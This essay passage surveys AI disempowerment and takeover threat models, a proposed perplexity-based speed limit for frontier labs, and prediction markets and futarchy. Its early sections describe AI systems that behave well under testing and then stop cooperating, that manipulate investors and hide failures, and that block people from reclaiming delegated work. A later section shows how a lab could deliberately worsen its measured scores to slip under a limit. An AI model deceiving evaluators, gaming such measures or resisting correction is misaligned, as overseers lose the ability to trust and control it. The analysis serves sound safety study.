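The first part starts from the fact that machine learning works by trial and error, so developers can train a system to raise any number they can measure, but have much more difficulty training one to achieve a goal they can't measure. A police force might train a system to reduce reported crime. At first the easiest way to do that may be to prevent crimes, but later it may be easier to discourage complaints and hide the force's failures. Similarly, investors may see their wealth grow on paper while AI advisers mislead them into thinking they are using it to change the world. Christiano expected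 such manipulation to become harder and harder to see through, because it would keep improving by trial and error while human reasoning would not.

In the second part, training produces systems that seek influence, whether or not developers intend it. Such a system has good reason to behave well during testing, so the tests may favour it. These systems could do useful work for years. Then a war, natural disaster or large cyberattack disrupts normal life, some of the systems stop cooperating, and the failures spread through a society that can no longer run without AI.

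The first part requires only that a Goodhart effect grow faster than people can correct it. If deceptions are easier to expose than to invent, competition might help, because a customer who distrusts one AI adviser can hire another to check its work. The second part requires more, because developers would have to create influence-seeking systems and fail to detect them.

In a 2021 interview for AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to take back work they had delegated to AI. He imagined AIs doing the work of the equivalent of 100 billion employees, about twelve for every person alive. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to change the arrangement. A company can dismiss one bad manager because the rest of its staff will carry on, but in this scenario nearly all the staff would oppose the change.

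### A production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told a story with more emphasis on competition. It begins with software that studies a company's finances and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their work. Companies that use it heavily make deals faster, and the others fall behind.

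Mostly automated firms in mining, property, construction and power begin to trade with one another, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. This "production web" soon needs no outside supplies. One firm develops software that can do engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

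The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Even the firms' boards cannot tell whether the machines are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawyers struggle to show any harm, because the web sells people excellent goods very cheaply and antitrust law looks mainly at harm to consumers. By the time everybody agrees that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The web gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

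Critch then changed the details, but each version ends the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms are doing. Some countries relax these reporting rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax theirs too.

He called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group arrives even if people take turns at the front, and anyone who wanders off catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, commented as tkgilbert that looking at monopolies, regulation and unions explains such a failure better than looking at what a particular firm did.

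Critch argued that aligning or shutting down particular AIs would therefore not be enough. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure, which he described as a problem of mechanism design. Christiano disagreed, and asked where a firm with an aligned AI would go wrong. He argued that this firm would also be fully automated, trade with the web and produce as efficiently as its rivals. Competition would explain why the firm worked hard and reinvested its profits, but not why it would use its resources against its own shareholders.

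Critch's story does not settle this, because the AIs in it are misaligned. Their real goals are opaque networks of numbers that training adjusted for productivity. The story shows how competition might lead companies to install such AIs, but it can't show that loyal AIs would produce the same outcome.

Alexander's lake is a better test. Suppose each of the thousand fish farms has an AI manager that is perfectly loyal to its owner. Each manager switches off its owner's filter because that saves the owner money, and all the owners end up with nothing. So loyalty alone does not prevent this kind of disaster, and the loss of water and oxygen that Critch describes is very similar. But all the owners would prefer a pact, and loyal AIs might be much better than people at drafting one and catching cheats. People who own no farm would still need somebody to represent them.

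The other difficulty is that keeping an AI loyal may take time. Suppose each change a firm makes raises its production by 0.1 percent. If its AI makes one change a day, production will be about 44 percent higher after a year. If a human board has to approve each change and meets once a week, the gain is about 5 percent. Even owners who want to stay in charge then have a strong reason to stop checking. Christiano's answer is weakest, and Critch's worry greatest, if people cannot trust the AI without checking it.

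### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument from firms to culture and government. It argues that these institutions serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people.

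In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of output pays for labour. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work, wages no longer supply that money. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. Cheap machine labour makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. Once too few of those tasks are left, wages fall, so an earlier rise in wages would not show that workers were safe.

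People might live well for a while on investments or government payments. Suppose they now spend 70 of every 100 dollars in the economy. If the economy grows tenfold and their spending doubles, they will be twice as rich but control only 14 percent of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if machines bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities. This could lead to the rich economy Bostrom had imagined, with nobody in it to benefit.

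Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so culture has depended on people. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them, which limits the damage. AIs could write, pass on and respond to ideas without that limit. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material became training data for later models. A few lines of text could then bring out a similar personality in other companies' systems.

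Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator must avoid angering too many soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded by oil revenue often give their citizens less of a say, perhaps because they don't depend on citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded by taxes from AI companies, and whose police and army are mostly machines, to have similar freedom to ignore its citizens.

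The obvious remedies can make matters worse. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everybody who has lost a job, people come to depend on the state just as it stops needing them. Companies that automate can also spend some of their profits lobbying against limits on automation. In this account, society can move in a direction that hardly anyone wants even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks.

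*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar stories for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose power. The objection is fair, because mass unemployment could cause a slump or a revolt, either of which might slow the building of data centres. But to have that effect, the upheaval would have to come while people still had some power.

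Christiano's question to Critch applies here too. People with loyal AI advisers could ask them whether they were losing control and what to do about it. This would help only if people could then act together, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Hanson and Assadi would add that people who keep their property can live without working. But those people would rely on the state to enforce their property rights, and the state would no longer need them.

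The link between usefulness and power is weaker than *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests. Pensioners do little paid work and do not serve in armies, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. Neither case is a full rebuttal, since pensioners have working relatives, workers expect to grow old themselves, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. But both suggest that rights people secure before they stop being useful can last a long time.

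Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They propose measuring it first, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

### Inside the laboratories

AI companies are good places to take such measurements, because AI already does much of their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and interrupt its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

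METR's study of Anthropic shows the current limits of outside scrutiny. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, but the agreement let METR publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the redacted material. Readers still have to trust METR, much as shareholders trust an auditor. Even with full access, researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret what they saw.

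Other organizations are now deploying AI agents too. The *risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026), on the Australian government's industry website, considers two approaches. An organization can tightly restrict what its agents may do, or it can let general-purpose agents operate under "polycentric governance", in which several authorities share control, as in Elinor Ostrom's villages. The report treats failures in the governance itself separately from failures in how agents interact, which is sensible because well-behaved agents can still have a bad supervisor. Restrictions are easier to check, but competition gradually weakens them in Critch's story.

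### A speed limit for AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that would slow the AI companies themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested that laboratories compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

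Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid being left behind. OpenAI was in the position of a fish farmer who runs a filter alone. It had paused work on its strongest models in September and said that it had lost ground to competitors as a result.

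To calculate perplexity, developers give a model some text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. The average inside the brackets, including its minus sign, is the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

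This is the logarithmic scoring rule behind Hanson's market maker, with the sign reversed. Under that rule, a forecaster who wants a good score does best by reporting their true beliefs. But a laboratory close to the limit wants a bad score, and it can get one by deliberately making its model's predictions worse.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but a company could be subtler. Suppose the model with a perplexity of 10 learns to give the correct word a probability of one in a million once in every hundred words. Its perplexity rises to about 11.2, but it predicts the other 99 words as well as before.

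Anthropic's chief science officer raised the same problem on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's figures and published Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on them. One was that a developer could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

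The other two concern reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns at this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes a similar comparison between GPT-4o and o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

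A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for its models and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

To deal with some of the cheating, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give a model a little extra training to bring out abilities its maker has hidden. But honest changes can be hard to tell from cheating. A company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several words at once, or to divide text into pieces differently, and either change would make the model's score hard to compare with earlier scores.

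Companies would also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If somebody stole those methods, or the limit ended, progress could jump. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on these methods as well, but they still favour the proposal because even a temporary delay gives people more time, and companies could improve the standard as they found its flaws.

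Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. That would make it harder to satisfy the limit with a trick that affects only one number. But someone independent would have to take the measurements, and companies would need a reason to stop when the results were bad. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

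## 2011 to 2026: what happened when the markets were built

Hanson's market maker had a large controlled trial in a forecasting tournament on world affairs, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, held from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups made predictions on 500 questions, such as whether a leader would stay in power, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The winner, the Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania, could compare several forecasting systems because it ran them side by side.

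### Markets against teams

The market's main rival was the prediction poll, in which organisers combine people's probability estimates and score each person for accuracy. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll to forecast 261 events. The market price beat a simple average of the poll answers. But teams of poll participants who could share information beat the market when the researchers used a more elaborate formula to combine their forecasts. The polls' lead was largest early in long-running questions.

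*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the formula, which drops old forecasts, gives more weight to people with good records, and then pushes the result away from 50 percent. Each person has only part of the evidence and so forecasts cautiously, which the last step corrects. In the tournament's final season, the formula turned an average forecast of 70 percent from the ordinary teams into about 78 percent. The most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as a middling one. A market also gives more influence to people with good records, because they have more money to bet, but it takes them time to win that money.

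In that first experiment, traders could deal only with one another. Atanasov and colleagues also report a season in which more than 1,300 people traded on 147 questions, about half of them in markets that used Hanson's market maker. Those markets were more accurate, particularly on questions that attracted few traders, the kind Hanson had designed the market maker to handle.

The final season tested "superforecasters", people who had finished in the top 2 percent of an earlier season. The table gives the average error across 136 questions, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

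| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave the right answer a probability of 67 percent would score about 0.215, and one who always gave it 72 percent would score about 0.156. The superforecasters' advantage was too large to attribute to chance, even though there were only a third as many of them. The polls' small advantage over the markets could be due to chance. A different market might have done better, because the traders used play money and some superforecasters chose which system to join.

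On this evidence, speculative markets gather information about as well as a well-run poll, and choosing the right people matters more than choosing between the two. Hanson's case for futarchy assumed that markets were the best institutions we know for this purpose. Markets do have one advantage for a government, because whoever runs a poll chooses the formula and the weights. That is harmless in a tournament but would give that person great power if laws depended on the answer.

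Even a good market may predict only slightly better than a simple model. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on Slate Star Codex's successor, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discussed a study in which markets predicted films' box office receipts about 6 percent better than a simple model. He thought this was more impressive than it sounds, because the model already used the number of screens showing each film and how often people searched for it online.

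### From a hobby to an industry

People worried about AI helped to build both prediction markets and websites that pool forecasts. In 2015 the physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded Metaculus, a website that combines probability forecasts. A year earlier he had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI safety, later gave Metaculus grants. Manifold, a play-money market where anyone can write a question, received an early grant from a programme that Alexander ran. These ties are good evidence that the enthusiasm of the Extropian years had survived, but the platforms stayed small.

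Radde (2026) found in *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* that combined trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026. It doubled in the last two months of that period, mostly because of sports. Trading on Kalshi alone came to about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gouker (2026) in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*. Almost half of that was in parlays, which pay only if several predictions all come true.

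The trading volume totals overstate how much money people risk. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) explains that its volume figures count each contract as one dollar, the amount it may pay out, regardless of its price. Someone who spends $5 on contracts at 5 cents each adds $100 to the total.

Politics is now a small part of the business. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that people traded $2.7 billion on the midterms, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections. The midterm figure is about a twentieth of what Kalshi and Polymarket traded in July alone.

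Alexander began *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on forecasting, in 2021, hoping for big, legal markets on important topics. When he looked back in the column in January 2026, the markets existed, but sports made up 81 percent of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37 percent of Polymarket's. He called the result "mostly degenerate gambling" and regretted whatever his own advocacy had done to bring it about. He thought regulation explained the difference between the exchanges, because American officials tolerated bets on sports but disliked bets on wars. The same dislike had helped to end the Policy Analysis Market in 2003.

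Alexander found the prices useful. Polymarket gave a 20 percent chance that Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month, which helped him judge how much the protests there mattered. He had expected such numbers to transform society, and he offered several possible reasons why they had not. People may not have caught on yet, since news reports about the protests did not mention the market. The numbers may not change many decisions, since few officials would act very differently at 20 percent than at 40. Society may also have improved a little without anyone noticing.

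His last reason was that the exchanges list the wrong questions. He cared about disputes such as whether AI will be misaligned and whether new housing policies will lower rents. These questions take years to settle, depend on what somebody decides, or have no clear test. An exchange can earn more from football bets with less trouble.

This is the most convincing explanation, because politics has made up only 4 percent of Kalshi's trading since July 2024. The suggestion that probabilities change few decisions would be a bigger problem for futarchy if true, since Hanson blamed bad policy mainly on a lack of information. But nobody has to act on Polymarket's prices, so their small effect does not show what would happen if a rule made them binding.

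As the exchanges grew, they also produced many small examples of a flawed measure. Traders bet over 100 million dollars on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, then argued over whether a dark jacket counted. Another contract was on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad, and it relied on maps from a respected research institute. A few hours before the deadline, somebody at the institute changed the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket paid the people who had bet on the capture, and the institute dismissed a member of staff. In a third case, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase ended a call with investors by reading out words that people had bet on.

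Alexander pointed out that Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi about five thousand, so a few scandals are weak evidence about the rest. That is fair for ordinary forecasting. Under futarchy, however, altering the map could determine whether a national law passes, and people would spend far more on that than they now do to win a bet.

The exchanges may not keep their freedom for long. They had argued that federal regulation put them beyond the reach of state gambling laws, but they began to support state regulation after a run of court defeats (Gouker 2026, *Can Prediction Markets Thread The Needle On State Taxation And Regulation?*). New York City Council investigators found that young people and individual account holders bore a disproportionate share of the losses (Gouker 2026, *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*). Well-informed traders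 can make a living only if others lose, and here much of the money came from people who were there to gamble.

### When a price is not an effect

Alexander considered conditional markets the strongest reason to think that betting could be revolutionary, but he saw what he called a fatal flaw in them. In his example, everyone agrees before an American election that the Democrats' policies would produce 3 percentage points more growth than the Republicans'. There is a 25 percent chance that somebody strikes oil before the vote. Oil would help the economy under either party, and it would help the Republicans, who hold the presidency, win.

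| | Chance | Growth if Democrats win | Growth if Republicans win | Chance that Republicans win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 10% | 7% | 90% |
| No oil | 75% | 5% | 2% | 50% |

A bet on growth under the Republicans counts only if they win. Oil is present in 37.5 percent of the cases where they win, so traders should expect growth of about 3.9 percent. Oil is present in only about 6 percent of the cases where the Democrats win, and traders should expect growth of 5.3 percent in those cases. The market therefore shows a gap of about 1.4 points, although the true effect is 3 points.

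With these numbers, the prices still favour the party with the better policies. But the chance of oil takes nearly 1.6 points off the Democrats' lead, however large their true lead is. If their policies were better by only 1 point, the prices would favour the Republicans by more than half a point, even though no trader had made a mistake.

Alexander suggested a second layer of markets. People would bet today on what the two conditional prices will be on the day before the election, and these bets would pay out whichever party won. Everyone will know about the oil by that day. The expected prices are 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25 for the Democrats and 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.25 for the Republicans, which gives the correct gap of 3. The method fails if voters act on things that no trader can see by the day before the election, such as how well their own businesses are doing. It would also give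 a manipulator a single day on which to move the price.

In an election, voters choose and the market price only informs them. The main disagreement about futarchy is whether the problem goes away when the price determines the choice. Anders_H suggested in 2015 that it would, as long as officials committed absolutely to following the market.

Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory, argued in 2017 that futarchy follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. Causal decision theory instead recommends the action with the best effects. The two disagree in Newcomb's problem, where you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds 1,000 dollars. The closed box holds a million dollars if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Whatever the closed box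 holds, taking both gets you 1,000 dollars more. But people who take only the closed box usually get the million, so a conditional market would value taking one box at about a million dollars and taking both at about 1,000. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right, but a government choosing a tax policy plainly wants to know the policy's effects.

In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight gave an example without a supernatural predictor and called the problem a fundamental flaw. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads and a 41 percent chance that it always lands tails. People trade contracts on each coin that pay a dollar if it lands heads. At the end somebody flips the coin with the higher price, and the market refunds all bets on the other.

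Coin A is the better choice by one point, but a trader should pay more for a contract on B. If other people discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, the contract will pay a dollar. The refund removes much of the risk, so the contract is worth more than 59 cents.

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up this market, and traders soon pushed coin B to 90 percent. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes the episode and objects that the test was artificial, because everyone knew the exact odds, which almost never happens in politics, and the organiser was going to reveal the truth about coin B before the market made its choice. The essay compares the design to a gerrymander, which shows that people can abuse elections but not that elections never work.

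If the truth about coin B is revealed before the decision, as promised, the market selects B if B always lands heads and A otherwise. The chance of heads is then 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84 percent, compared with 60 percent for choosing A at the start. A price of 90 percent is a bad forecast of how B will land, but it does no harm if people wait for the answer. The market makes a worse choice only if traders expect to learn something in time and then do not. The loss in this example is one percentage point, though it could be larger in others.

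Dynomight also proved that no change to the payments can remove the flaw as long as the market refunds bets on rejected policies. Suppose two traders agree about what will happen whenever the government adopts a policy, but disagree about what the policy would have done in the cases where the government rejects it. They will pay the same price despite disagreeing about the policy's effect, because neither can win or lose anything in the cases they disagree about.

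Hanson had acknowledged part of the problem in 2013, when he wrote that prices mislead when officials know things that speculators do not. He proposed letting the market decide, letting officials trade, or deciding a small share of cases at random. He replied to Dynomight that prices will settle on whichever estimate makes traders the most money, and that decisions should use the same estimate. This reply does not show that the estimate measures a policy's effect, which was the point in dispute.

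The 2026 essay that imagined Pork, Inc. buying its way to a contract argued that traders can create the distortion without any officials involved. Its example is a plan to build an enormous bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. Suppose traders believe that the market approves such extravagance only when the economy is strong. Traders with good news about the economy will then bet on approval, which makes the belief true.

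As an invented example, suppose national welfare is 0.6 in good times and 0.4 in bad times, the two are equally likely, and the bull lowers welfare by 0.01. If the market approves the bull 80 percent of the time in good times and 20 percent of the time in bad times, traders should expect welfare of 0.55 with approval and 0.44 without it. The bull looks very beneficial, so it passes. If coin tosses made 5 percent of the decisions, the gap would shrink only from 0.11 to about 0.10. They would have to make more than nine in ten decisions before traders expected lower welfare with the bull than without it.

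The example shows that futarchy could get stuck with a false belief, but not that it usually would. Traders might equally believe that approval of a bull is no evidence about the economy, and then the market price would reflect only the bull's cost. The coin experiment showed that real traders do take the refund into account, even for play money. Dynomight favoured running more conditional markets, as long as people treat their prices like any other correlation. That advice is useful to a minister who consults the markets, but under futarchy the prices decide the policy and no official interprets them first.

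### Futarchy in use

Manifold's users also tried futarchy in a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent called Tumbles. Before each round, Tumbles chose a move. Traders then bet, for each of the three moves, on whether Manifold would win the match if it played that move next. Manifold played the move with the highest price each round and won the match 4–3. Someone who picked moves at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is weak evidence that the markets helped.

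In a more serious trial in September 2025, Geodesic, a new AI safety organisation, asked the public to help choose research projects for MARS, a mentoring programme in Cambridge, England. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) listed nine proposals in three groups, and traders on Manifold chose one from each group.

Geodesic had no share price to measure success by, so it chose five yes-or-no outcomes. The first was that the project would produce a LessWrong post within six months that got at least 50 upvotes. The second raised the threshold to 150. The other three were that the team would put a paper online within nine months, that a leading machine-learning conference would accept it, and that it would collect ten citations within a year. Each proposal's score was the average of its five prices.

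Bolton Bailey, who had run the coin market, noticed that adding up the prices could favor the wrong project, because the questions about acceptance and citations applied only if there was a paper. Suppose project A has an 80 percent chance of producing a paper, and any paper it produces has a 50 percent chance of acceptance and a 50 percent chance of ten citations. Its three prices add up to 180. Project B has only a 20 percent chance of producing a paper, but any paper it produces is certain to be accepted and to get ten citations. Its prices add up to 220, so B wins. On average, though, A would achieve 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.6 of the three outcomes, and B only 0.6.

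Geodesic agreed that the rule could be "a bit silly" in extreme cases, but kept it because people could see at a glance which project was ahead. It argued that real proposals would not differ as much as A and B, since a small team could fairly easily write some sort of paper in nine months. That is a reasonable defence for a small experiment, but it is still striking that people who work on AI safety wrote a measure that could reward a project for being unlikely to produce anything. Upvotes are also a weak point, because anyone who bets on a LessWrong post can vote for it.

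The traders' first choice was a project on whether an AI that pretends to accept new goals during training keeps its old ones. They also chose a study of whether language models can monitor their own internal predictions, and one on whether models behave differently on tasks that people cannot oversee well. Some of the citation counts may not be final until 2027. Even good results would not show that the market chose well, because the rejected projects have no results for comparison. A better test would also fund some proposals that the traders ranked low.

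Cryptocurrency organisations use futarchy with real money. MetaDAO, which runs on the Solana blockchain, began to govern itself this way in late 2023. It uses the rule Hanson proposed for companies, but with the price of its token instead of a share price. A proposal passes if the token's price with the proposal stays far enough above its price without the proposal. MetaDAO does not need a welfare formula, because token owners mostly want the price to rise.

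*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways to rob such an organisation. In one example, a consultant asks for a million dollars for work that nobody needs. A token is worth a dollar if the proposal fails and 98 cents if it passes, but the proposal needs a token price of at least 1.02 dollars to pass. The consultant offers to buy every token at that price, overpaying by 4 cents each if the proposal passes. If other traders sell 10 million tokens, this costs the consultant 400,000 dollars, leaving a profit of 600,000. The scheme loses money only if they sell more than 25 million. If the proposal fails, the consultant gets back the money spent on tokens.

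A threat can work without any overpayment. Suppose a firm that helps the token trade smoothly asks for 500,000 dollars for services worth 100,000, and threatens to walk out unless it is paid. The token's price is 99 cents if the proposal passes and, because of the threat, 96.5 cents if it fails, so the proposal clears a hurdle of 2 percent. The prices are accurate, because paying is better than suffering the damage. An organisation known to refuse every such demand would receive fewer of them, but an organisation that must always choose the option with the higher price cannot adopt that policy.

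One reader thought the danger was more theoretical than practical. Token holders would expect an organisation that gave in once to give in again, so they would sell heavily if a greedy proposal looked likely to pass. The reader recalled reasoning this way about a real organisation, where one overpriced contract might cost 1 or 2 percent but would have justified a discount of 5 to 10 percent. Such selling would make robbery more expensive but not rule it out. The essay recommends human reviewers who can reject vague or threatening proposals, but says that dishonest reviewers could let their own proposals through.

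### Prices and forecasts about AI

By January 2026 Polymarket had contracts on which company would have the best AI model on a given date. None ran beyond the middle of the year, and Polymarket usually settled them by a public leaderboard, a method that could not work for a contract on whether AI will be misaligned.

In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in "AGI and the EMH" that long-term interest rates already reflect what markets expect from AI. People have less reason to save today if they expect AI to make everyone rich in ten years, or to kill everyone. They would save less and borrow more, which should raise real interest rates (rates adjusted for inflation). Long-term real rates were low, so the three concluded that markets did not expect either kind of transformation in the next thirty years.

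A simplified version of the theory shows how large the effect should be. It assumes that people are not impatient and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If incomes will certainly grow by 2 percent a year, the ten-year real rate is also 2 percent. A 20 percent chance that growth will instead be 30 percent a year raises the rate to about 4.1 percent. A 20 percent chance that everyone will die within the ten years raises it from 2 percent to about 4.3 percent.

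The ten-year American real rate rose from about 1.3 percent in January 2023 to about 2 percent in mid-2025. That is much less than the 2-point rise in the example, and heavy government borrowing or spending on data centres could explain it without any expectation of explosive growth or extinction.

The example also shows that no one can tell a wonderful future from a fatal one by looking at rates, since 4.1 and 4.3 percent are nearly the same. Rates are also accurate only if people who know better can profit by correcting them, which is hard when the risk is extinction. Someone who is certain of extinction gains by borrowing money and spending it in time, much as Yudkowsky took Caplan's 100 dollars in advance, but no bank will lend an ordinary person very much on those terms. A fund could bet that rates will rise, but it would win only if other investors came to share its fears while there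 was still time to spend the money. Rates may therefore be wrong for years without offering anyone an easy profit, which makes them more like the price of Yudkowsky's overpriced house than the price of a share.

AI systems now make forecasts without needing a prize as an incentive. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Alexander reports a claim by the founder of one start-up, Preseen, that its system had turned 35 dollars into 2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander asked a rival system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes and 8 dollars to produce an estimated probability of 7 percent. Preseen's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave a range of 5 to 10 percent.

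Other evidence also put the best AI systems about level with the best human forecasters. Humans took the top two places in a recent season of the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, and Preseen's system came third. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions drawn from prediction platforms. These questions often concern unusual events that a model cannot simply look up.

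Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament's winning team, was less impressed. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he pointed out that the superforecasters' answers in that comparison were two years old and concerned different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had acknowledged that its comparison with the 2024 answers grows less reliable over time, and planned to collect new answers in the autumn of 2026. The Metaculus Cup avoids this problem because people and machines answer the same questions at the same time, though with fifty questions, luck can still affect the results a lot.

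Alexander thought these systems might succeed where conditional markets fail. A user can ask the system what a policy would cause, and there is no refund to exploit. But developers have to test its skill on other questions, since nobody can check most claims about what a rejected policy would have done.

He also asked how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty that slowed AI down and let each side verify what the other's data centres were doing. One system gave a probability of 1 percent and the other 2.2 percent. Alexander's own movement had recently put its money and energy into such a treaty, and he did not accept the forecasts. He argued that the systems had been shown to be accurate on near-term elections and wars, but not on long-term or very strange events, and that AI experts had sometimes predicted AI better than superforecasters had. He admitted that it looked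 bad to reject the systems' forecasts the first time they contradicted his views.

Extinction is much less like the questions these systems have been trained on. Developers can score a system on thousands of elections and football matches and correct it when it is wrong. They cannot do this for forecasts of extinction, because as long as anyone is alive to check, no extinction will have happened, whether the system put the risk at 1 percent a year or 20 percent.
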